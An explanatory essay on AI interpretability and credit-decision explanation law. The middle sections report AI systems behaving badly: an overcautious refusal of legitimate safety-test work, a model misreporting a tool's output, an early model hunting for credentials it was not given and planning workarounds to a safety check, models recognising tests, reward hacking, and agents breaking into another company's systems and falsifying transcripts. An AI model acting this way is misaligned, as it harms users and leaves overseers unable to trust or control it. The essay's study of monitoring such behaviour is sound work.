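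Hilton's number is probably best read as "almost nothing". There is no agreed unit for measuring a model's inner workings, and counting neurons, circuits or behaviours would each give a different percentage.

### From single neurons to whole answers

Small errors add up when an answer depends on many neurons. Suppose it depends on 50, and each description has a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 are right is

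$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8 percent. For the 257 neurons that Arora and colleagues found behind the Dallas answer, it would be about two in a million. To be 90 percent sure of all 50 descriptions, a researcher would need each one to be right 99.8 percent of the time.

This illustration borrows the 95 percent from Goodfire's test, which measured judgements about passages, not the share of descriptions that are right. The errors may also not be independent, and one wrong description doesn't necessarily invalidate an explanation. Arora and colleagues found six groups of neurons for the Dallas question, and the label "Texas" could still fit a group if one of its neurons were described wrongly. Researchers can also test the group as a whole by steering it. Such a test is more useful for understanding a particular decision than a high average score across millions of neurons.

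Even 50 perfect descriptions might not show what the neurons do together. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) compares the problem to predicting the paths of three bodies that attract each other by gravity. Newton's equations completely describe the forces on each body, but no general formula gives their future positions, so physicists have to compute the motion step by step. Researchers who know what every neuron does may also have to run the model to find out its output.

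### Does size make explanation harder?

Sarkar's main argument is that explanations of the same length have to leave out more as models grow. An explanation can contain only so much before it overwhelms people, and anything short of a full list of the parameters and activations leaves something out. A 200-word explanation would have one word for every 350 million parameters in Llama-3-70B and one for every 14 billion in K3.

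The arithmetic is right, but much of what an explanation leaves out may be irrelevant. The lender's explanation, that one missed payment fewer would have been enough, would be just as good if its formula had a million more terms that were zero for every applicant. Sarkar similarly notes that engineers can model the flow of water without following its molecules, and that an employee who arrives late can say the bus was cancelled without describing what went on in their brain.

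Sarkar thinks that explainability may never catch up with complexity, but that this is less of a problem than it seems because people use most technology for low-stakes work and rarely want an explanation of it. Sarkar recognises that this argument is less reassuring for a general-purpose model, which may do both trivial and risky jobs.

The number of parameters is therefore a crude guide to how much an explanation has to cover. A more useful measure is how much of the model is needed for each token. In 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons had to be kept on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. The table gives the results for the dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

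| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. This fits Cammarata's view that neurons become more specialised in larger networks. The number of neurons needed still rose in every family, but more slowly than the number of parameters. A person who spent one second on each neuron needed for a single token would take about four hours in the smallest Gemma model and more than three days in the largest.

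These counts are much higher than the few hundred neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits because they cover a broader task. Keeping the model's predictions nearly unchanged across all kinds of text takes many more neurons than choosing between "is" and "are". An applicant who wants to know why the answer was "refuse" and not "approve" needs only the smaller set of neurons, if researchers can find it.

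Mixtures of experts complicate the comparison. Their neurons look unusually selective, but each neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. If an expert receives mostly numbers, all its neurons will seem to respond specifically to numbers. inneratom-ai checked this in two models by replacing the router with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, and sorting the same tokens. The neurons then looked almost as selective, which means that much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

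The effect could be large in K3, where the average expert processes fewer than 2 percent of tokens. This would make K3's neurons easier to label, but each label would hold only for tokens that reach that neuron's expert. If a nearly complete account of one token required 12 percent of K3's active neurons, as inneratom-ai found for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it would involve about 600,000 neurons. The true number could be quite different, since the largest model in these tests has only 35 billion parameters.

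## Has looking inside helped with deployed models?

A method that reveals only part of how a model works may still help developers find out why the model misbehaved. Anthropic describes several such investigations in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Its researchers use sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs, and networks called verbalizers that describe activations in prose.

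### Three puzzles in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model had a maths problem and a software tool to help solve it. The right answer was 491. The tool returned 492, but Claude told the user that it had returned 491. Automated behavioural tests had already found this habit, and the researchers looked inside the model to find the cause.

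Anthropic at first suspected dishonesty, because features for deception were active. An attribution graph suggested instead that Claude had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that this earlier result influenced its reply more than the tool's 492. Anthropic concluded that Claude had not changed the number in order to deceive.

Claude does seem to have registered the discrepancy afterwards. The deception features were active on the words that followed "491", and the verbalizer described a deceptive response in progress. When the researchers had Claude write the user's next message, in one version the user asked whether the output was really 491. The graph is good evidence of where the number came from, but it doesn't explain why Claude then didn't correct itself. Still, a developer who had looked only at the deception features might have tried to train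 away a motive the model did not have.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 also sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message began "Mom is sleeping in the next room" and later mentioned drinking vodka, and Claude answered in Russian. A feature for Russia had been active since the word "next", several words before the mention of vodka, and the verbalizer's output also mentioned Russian at that point. The vodka therefore wasn't the initial trigger, though this doesn't show what in the first few words was. The researchers checked five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and found signs of the language long before Claude wrote any of it.

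In the last puzzling case, a user asked Claude to help make safety tests more realistic, so that a model would not know it was being tested. Claude refused on the grounds that this would undermine safety testing, although the request was meant to improve it. The reason made so little sense that the researchers wondered whether it was a cover story. They found that features for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the user's message, before Claude had written anything. They found no new signs of concealment where Claude gave its reasons. They concluded that Claude had honestly mistaken a legitimate request for a harmful one.

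Opus 4.6 refused 14 percent of such requests in Anthropic's test, compared with around 60 percent for the previous generation. The analysis can't have caused that improvement, because it examined one of Opus 4.6's remaining refusals.

The conclusion also rests partly on features that were *not* active, which is weaker evidence because an autoencoder with no feature for this kind of concealment would have given the same result. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind on the general point. He is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

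### Reckless actions by Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later, Anthropic applied these tools on a larger scale to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released only to selected partners. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, then sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 percent for a comparison set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed the uninteresting ones, such as stories in which a character lied. People then read the most worrying of the rest.

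The sorting is essential because the threshold produces many false alarms. If the system monitored 20 statistically independent features, about 18 percent of ordinary transcripts would exceed the threshold on at least one.

In one flagged transcript, Mythos had to delete some files, but a bug in the exercise had left it without a tool to do so. It emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model considered this workaround. The solution was valid, so a check of the result alone would probably have passed it. Anthropic worried that rewarding the workaround could teach the model to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

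Anthropic fixed some of the training problems it found this way, but it never used the features as a training signal. This was sensible, because a model rewarded for keeping a "deception" feature inactive might learn to deceive without activating it.

The researchers also studied reckless actions by early versions of Mythos. In one session, a user asked Mythos to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. Mythos reported that it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" Mythos then searched for credentials that nobody had given it, eventually trying to extract them from another program's memory. During the search, features for security risks and for persisting after a failure were active. A log of its commands would have revealed what Mythos did, but the features also showed that it already represented the actions as risky, so a warning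 about the risk might not have stopped it.

In another session, an automated safety check blocked part of a script. Mythos acknowledged that the check was right, then planned a workaround. The check blocked that too, and Mythos gave up. Features for secrecy and evasion were active while Mythos wrote the plan, although the text mentioned neither. According to the verbalizer, however, Mythos regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. As with the "deception" feature in the case of the wrong number, the label "secrecy" does not settle what the model intended.

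To find out what drove destructive actions, the researchers cut real transcripts off just before one occurred and had Mythos continue from there while they changed its activations. Strengthening patterns for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, while strengthening those for negative emotions, or for a careful and systematic character, made them less likely. Features for breaking rules made the action more likely in some contexts but made Mythos more cautious in others, apparently because the violation became more prominent. Switching off a "rule-breaking" feature therefore may not improve behaviour.

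Anthropic believes such actions are much rarer and less severe in the final version. It traced some of them to training data that had rewarded them, but struggled to explain the changes during training with a more general internal mechanism.

### Models that recognise tests

Developers could do without most of this if behavioural tests were reliable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested an early version of Opus 4.6, found a reason to doubt that they are, and its results appear in the model's system card.

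| Result | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognising tests when asked, but it mentioned them least often. Someone who read only its transcripts could conclude that it had become less suspicious. However, Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that early versions often mentioned being tested, and decided that its results could not count as evidence for or against the model's good behaviour.

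Anthropic had met this problem before, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and solved it with a very simple method. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda recounts that Sonnet's score for misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, apparently because it could detect when it was being tested. The researchers recorded its activations on one prompt about being tested and another about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model ran. Sonnet then seemed less able to detect tests, so the tests became informative again. Nanda considers this one of the best examples of useful interpretability, and says that years of work on reverse-engineering whole models contributed nothing to it.

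### Google DeepMind's disappointment with autoencoders

Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year, it tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately, and Nanda says he learned little from this. The team then tried using the autoencoders for practical tasks. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025) reports that an ordinary probe detected prompts with harmful intent better than classifiers built from autoencoder features did, particularly on kinds of prompts absent from the training examples.

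A probe has an advantage over an autoencoder because it can use everything in the activations, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and because researchers can train it on exactly the concept they want. Nanda found that autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at detecting or changing a known concept, but were "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations that nobody had expected. Claude's switch to Russian is an example, since hardly anyone investigating it would have trained a probe to detect the user's native language.

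Neurons have a similar advantage and weakness. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text without extra training. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse engineering in favour of solving specific safety problems. Progress would now depend on proxy tasks, which researchers can measure today and which resemble problems they expect to face later. One example is making a current model stop believing that it is being tested. Nanda still leaves room for curiosity, but the team tries to stop exploring after about two weeks and find a task that would show whether it has learned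 anything true and useful. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, calls the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

Some people objected to the change. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measurement, and warns that a verbalizer can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical benefits of their theories before inventing them. This is a fair argument for keeping some basic research, but a less persuasive defence of the work DeepMind gave up, because the team had relied mainly on a reconstruction score to guide that work, and autoencoders with nearly random directions can also score well on it.

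### Investigators with and without access

The system cards describe investigations that worked, so it is hard to tell from them how often the tools would help. A fairer test compares how well the same investigator does on the same model with and without access to its internals.

The results so far are mixed. In the trial by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, explanations of activations made AI agents at least four times as likely to find the motive hidden in Claude Haiku 3.5, but the agents still failed about six times out of seven.

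*AuditBench* (2026) makes a broader comparison, using 56 models that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompted the model, particularly those that used a second model to write a wide variety of prompts. Some tools worked well when tested alone but didn't help the agent, which had to decide when to use them and how to interpret their output. An auditor with a limited budget should probably start by asking the model many varied questions.

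However, questioning a model doesn't always reveal what it has learned. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Such models give worse answers on the subject, so a tester who only asked questions might conclude that the knowledge was gone. Evidence from the neurons suggested that most of the methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Comparing each neuron before and after a round of training also helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had added.

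### A warning without an explanation

Probes may be the interpretability tools best suited to everyday use, even though they explain the least. A developer can check every conversation for misuse by having a second language model read it, but this could double the cost of running the service. A probe adds almost no cost because it uses activations the first model has already computed. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes systems that combine probes with a second model and reduce both costs and errors.

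Goodfire has built probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on a task instead of doing it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating. The probes can detect this signal while the model is still working, so an operator could use it to stop the model. But a probe produces only a score, which would not explain how the model came to cheat or what the rest of its computation was doing.

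Such a probe may be enough for a developer who needs to know which of a million conversations to read, but it does little to explain a decision to a user.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. On 3 December 2026, the company's interpretability team explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it had changed direction. Its main focus used to be a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of models fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

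Lindsey gives several reasons. One is that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to be able to explain publicly why these incidents happened. The team also hopes to anticipate how training will affect a model's behaviour. It will continue some basic research on how models think and generalise.

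These are mostly reasons the work has become urgent. Lindsey does not say that full understanding is impossible, and the change is less of a retreat from Amodei's target than it may seem. Problems can be detected without fully understanding the mechanism, just as the researchers could find out where 491 came from without understanding the rest of Claude.

Even so, there is little public evidence that the target is within reach. Showing that tools "reliably detect most" problems requires a set of known problems and a count of how many the tools find. The system cards give examples instead, and the agents that investigated Haiku usually missed the one planted problem.

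### The incident nobody looked inside

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the reports by OpenAI and the evaluation group METR for any sign that somebody had examined what the model was computing at the time. Neither report contained the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

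METR worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. It found that the agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out more skillful falsification that it had missed. It also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers. Activations would have been useful as a record that the agents had not written.

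This doesn't show that interpretability would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI believes its existing monitor, which reads written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before it happened if the monitor had been running. Henry also cites the DeepMind team's view that most interpretability techniques work poorly on large models that act over many steps and reason at length, as these agents do.

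OpenAI has since shown more interest in the subject. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders held talks with Goodfire while staff were trying to understand the summer's security breaches. In November, OpenAI named Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as four outside groups that would assess its models on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as independently evaluating the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The groups work in a secure environment, under rules for publication, disputes and conflicts of interest. The conflict-of-interest rules matter particularly for Goodfire because OpenAI has considered buying it.

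Goodfire has also studied models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which has published its data and software for the later stages of training. Goodfire used these to predict how training would change a model's behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and test fixes that kept the model's improved abilities. Outsiders could not repeat this for Kimi K3 with only its public weights, because they would need the training examples.

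## What explanation does the law require?

EU and US law both require a lender that refuses somebody credit to explain the refusal. The explanation must truthfully tell the applicant what counted against them, but it doesn't have to describe the model's neurons or circuits.

### The €10 phone contract

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Even when a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can put their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

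Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions entitles people to an explanation of a particular decision about them, because the regulation mentions such an explanation only in its preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

In that case, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, but the agency replied that this was a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in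 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, saying that CK had received enough information.

CK appealed, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert. The expert thought CK should get her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

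The Court of Justice of the European Union, by contrast, held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the system's complexity does not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier. The agency also had to explain why the result it gave CK differed from the one that led to her being refused.

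In the judgment, explaining the "mechanism" means describing the procedure in plain terms. A bank would fail this test if it sent an applicant all of Kimi K3's parameters or a perfect circuit trace.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, but it is less clear how anyone would enforce it. The court in Vienna had asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation, and the Court of Justice confirmed only that she could check her personal data. CK had reason to be suspicious because an excellent score did not fit with a refusal. She might never have suspected a false explanation that was consistent with the refusal.

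Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This procedure works well for a secret formula but would help much less with a very large language model, because a judge who had all the parameters still could not read the reasons for the model's output from them.

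### Article 86 of the AI Act

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each of the machine's decisions. The Court had already limited this tactic in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, someone who is seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation that used it what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies even when a person makes the final decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes.

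It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed part of it. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement to 2 December 2027 covers the first three sections of Chapter III for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit assessment. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until those rules apply.

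### Specific reasons in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required US lenders to give reasons for denying credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, explains the requirement in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender must disclose its principal reasons, and they must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

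This duty is modest, but the reasons given must be accurate. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the decision, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender must list every principal reason, although the CFPB thinks that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender also cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the text quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*.

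The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it said that lenders cannot excuse themselves because their technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In 2023, it warned against giving vague reasons (CFPB, 2024). If a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason to give, even if the lender believes the profession matters because of what it pays.

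Neither circular is in effect today. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among dozens of documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to the withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2025), the agency withdrew them because it wanted to issue guidance only where it reduced the burden on companies, and because it was cutting back enforcement. The notice raises no specific objection to either circular and describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

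The duty has not changed, because the circulars only interpreted it. The rule that a lender can't just tick the nearest reason on a standard form was still in an appendix to Regulation B in August 2026, according to a copy on the website CustomsMobile. But lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the CFPB would apply the rules to complex models, and they have less reason to fear that it will act. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still enforce consumer credit law. One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), oversees national banks. The campaign group Better Markets says the OCC's AI guidance ignores the fair-lending risk when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

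### What could the lender honestly write?

Suppose a US lender gives a very large language model each applicant's form, bank statements and covering letter. The model returns a score from 0 to 1, and the lender approves anyone who gets at least 0.50. An applicant with two missed payments scores 0.35, so the lender rejects the application and has to write the applicant a letter.

"Your score was too low" would be honest but not a sufficient reason. The lender could prompt the model for an explanation, and the model might generate "income insufficient for the amount requested". That sentence may sound right without describing anything that affected the score. *Risks of Gen AI*, by the law firm KWM, warns that passing on such an explanation could count as misleading conduct in Australia. Attribution scores could suggest which facts to look at, but they don't reliably show what would happen if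 those facts were different.

The best option is to change the facts and run the model again. Both official methods for choosing principal reasons compare an applicant's points on each factor with an average, and a language model doesn't award such points. However, the commentary allows other methods that give substantially similar results, so the lender might replace each fact with a value typical of people who only just passed. These are invented results:

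| Change to the file | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | Refused |
| One missed payment instead of two | 0.55 | Approved |
| Income one band higher | 0.45 | Refused |
| Two more years in the job | 0.42 | Refused |
| Spelling corrected in the covering letter | 0.65 | Approved |

If the lender tested only changes to payments, income and employment, it would give "missed payments" as the reason. This would be true, since one fewer missed payment would have been enough to change the decision. But the spelling mattered more, so the lender would unknowingly omit a principal reason.

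A lender that found the spelling effect would have to disclose it. It would also have a legal problem, because spelling mistakes may be more common among people who grew up speaking another language. US law has often treated a practice as discriminatory if it harms one group more than others without good reason, whatever the lender intended. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise claims on that basis, according to the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations have sued to overturn this change and two others. The rule did not change the duty to give reasons, and the applicant may learn from an accurate letter that spelling played a part.

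The model may react to any combination of the thousands of words in the file, and the lender can't test them all. A fully honest lender would therefore write something like, "Your two missed payments counted against you. With one, we would have approved the loan. We do not know whether something else in your file counted for more." The first two sentences are close to what the Court of Justice suggested for CK. US law requires the lender to identify its principal reasons, and in the third sentence the lender admits that it can't.

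Giving the model less to read would help. If it saw only ten yes-or-no facts, there would be 1,024 possible applications, and the lender could run them all to learn exactly how the model treats every applicant. But a lender that used so few facts would have little need for a language model.

### Using the model only to read

The same model could instead extract facts from the documents and pass them to the simple loan formula used earlier. If it extracts income band 4, two missed payments and one year of employment, the applicant again gets 3 of the 5 points required.

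The lender can now give "missed payments" and "length of employment" as its reasons. Those are the two factors on which this applicant fell below the average for people who only just passed, and the gap was larger for missed payments. The lender also knows that nothing else was scored, so bad spelling could affect the result only by causing the model to misread a fact.

The model's output is now a statement about the applicant, such as "missed two payments", which the applicant can check against their bank records. Suppose the model mistook a returned transfer for a missed payment. Once the applicant points this out, the score rises to 6 and the lender approves the loan, even though nobody understands the model any better than before or knows why it made the mistake.

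Colorado will give applicants a better chance to catch such errors from 1 January 2027, when its law will require banks to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data used to refuse them and let them correct inaccuracies, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). An applicant can check three extracted facts in a minute, but correcting a file is much harder when every fact in it is accurate and the refusal resulted from the model's assessment of the covering letter.

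The arrangement works only if the model extracts facts and leaves the judging to the formula. If one of the fields were "reliability, from 1 to 10", the model would be making the decision again, and the applicant would have no record to check the number against. The lender should also compare a sample of the extracted facts with the original documents, since the model may misread some kinds of payslip more often than others. Using only the extracted facts gives up any accuracy the model would have gained from the rest of the file, though that gain over a good simple scoring model may or may not be large.

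### Are people any easier to explain?

*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the US law firm Debevoise, argues that critics hold AI decisions to a standard that people don't meet. It gives the example of a loan officer who may not know how much each factor contributed to a refusal. Her view of the economy may have influenced her, and she may not know why she doubted that the applicant's second income would last. Likewise, lawyers who interview a student for a job may each give a different reason for hiring the student.

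Debevoise distinguishes an account of a model's inner workings from information that is easier to supply: the data used in a decision, the steps that people and software took, and the main factors behind the result. It argues that organisations can already explain most decisions by generative AI about as well as they can explain human decisions. They would do this by recording the inputs, the instructions and the checks that staff carried out.

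Debevoise is right that the law doesn't require an account of the model's inner workings. US rules don't require a full account of a loan officer's thinking either, only reasons that relate to what she actually reviewed. Debevoise's argument is weaker on how to identify the main factors in a decision. In its example of a tool that scores job applications, it supposes that the machine could name the two factors that weighed most heavily, yet it also says that a language model's account of its own reasons is almost certainly inaccurate. A record of inputs and instructions shows what the model could have used and what it was told to do, but not which factors it relied on. For example, a model told to ignore spelling may still have taken it into account.

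A loan officer's account may be inaccurate too, but her manager can ask why she refused this applicant over two missed payments when she approved someone with three last week. She may realise that she made a mistake, and she has a reason to be careful because she could lose her job. Asking a model the same question produces more text, with no guarantee that it describes either decision. The lender can, however, run the model a thousand times with one fact changed, a test that wouldn't work on the officer because she would remember the file. A model can't take responsibility for a decision. The lender is legally responsible in both cases, and it needs somebody who can defend the decision. The GDPR's right to human intervention does little for the applicant if the person who steps in sees only a score of 0.35.

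Scale also matters, because a model repeats the same fault in every application it handles. Suppose a lender has 100 loan officers who each handle 4,000 applications a year, and one of them always misreads a kind of payslip that appears in one application out of 200, so she wrongly refuses 20 people a year. A model with the same fault that handled all 400,000 applications would wrongly refuse 2,000, and they might get the same answer from any other lender that used it. The lender could correct the fault for everyone at once, but only after somebody noticed it. The pattern would be fairly easy to spot if all 2,000 letters gave "unable to verify income" as the reason, but the letters would hide it if the model had made up a different plausible reason for each applicant.

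## Can vendors build complex systems that stay explainable?

A lender that uses a language model only to read documents, and leaves the decision to a short formula, has a complex system and can still explain its refusals. Some vendors promise more than this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system is opaque because of how its makers chose to design it.
2. Other designs avoid the opacity at little cost in performance.
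3. Buyers and regulators may therefore demand explainable systems.

Other vendors hold that the strongest systems are unavoidably opaque. IBM's *What is black box AI?* says that the power of the most advanced models "comes at the price of lower interpretability", and that simpler models can't do some of the same jobs. Glover's *What Is Black Box AI?* quotes Stephanie Pulford, head of data at the AI company ON, who says that some of the best algorithms use logic people can't understand, and often outperform models people can understand.

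The first premise is true in a limited sense. Nobody set out to make Kimi K3's parameters unreadable, but a lender that uses K3 to score loans has chosen it over a formula. The second premise matters more, because if no explainable design can do the job, a buyer who insists on one gets a worse system or none at all.

### Rudin's dilemma

The best-known argument for demanding interpretable models comes from Rudin. Suppose a vendor supplies a second, simpler model to explain a black box. If the simpler model always gives the same answer, it could replace the black box. If it is sometimes wrong, people can't tell which explanations to believe, so they can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. If the explanations were right 90 percent of the time, a lender that sent 10,000 refusal letters would give a wrong explanation in about 1,000 of them.

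The first half of the dilemma applies to explanations that cover every case, but many explanations are narrower. A lender's statement that "we would have approved the loan if you had missed one fewer payment" can be completely true, and the lender can check it by rerunning the model with that change. The lender still needs the model, because that statement can't be used to score the next applicant.

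Rudin also objects that such counterfactuals don't help people who must weigh facts left out of the model. COMPAS, for example, doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge must consider it without knowing how much weight COMPAS gives the factors it does include.

Defenders of post-hoc explanations mostly dispute the second half. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists deliberately use simplifications that are not strictly true. Engineers, for example, rely on the ideal gas law, though it ignores the attraction between molecules. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts approximations provided their departures from the model are known, bounded and validated.

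The evidence on whether imperfect explanations help people is mixed. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite an experiment in which explanations made users better at predicting how a model would respond to changed inputs. In another, radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when it highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations made the combined decisions of people and AI worse, and one in which people trusted empty explanations about as much as real ones.

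An average error rate is enough for some purposes, such as deciding whether a tool helps radiologists overall. It is less useful to a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know whether their own explanation is right. Engineers know at what pressures the gas law fails, but a lender that knows only that 10 percent of its explanations are wrong can't tell which rejection letters to correct.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, worked out what else a person must know for an explanation to be informative. They start with every model the person considers possible and keep those that give the observed prediction. They then discard any for which the explanation would be false. If the remaining models could still treat new cases in all the same ways as before this last step, the explanation was uninformative.

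For tabular data (rows and columns), they prove that counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Limiting how sharply the function can change or how many levels the tree can have makes the explanations informative.

Suppose a lender tells an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have scored 0.55, when the pass mark is 0.50. If a small change in income can change the score by any amount, the applicant can't tell whether £46,000 would pass. But if the lender can guarantee that a £1,000 change in income never changes the score by more than 0.01, the applicant knows that any income from £40,000 to £50,000 would pass.

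Rudin's distrust is therefore too strong for models with a known limit of this kind, but closer to right for models without one. The vendor of a trillion-parameter language model would struggle to guarantee such a limit, because adding the word "not" to a prompt can reverse the answer.

### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

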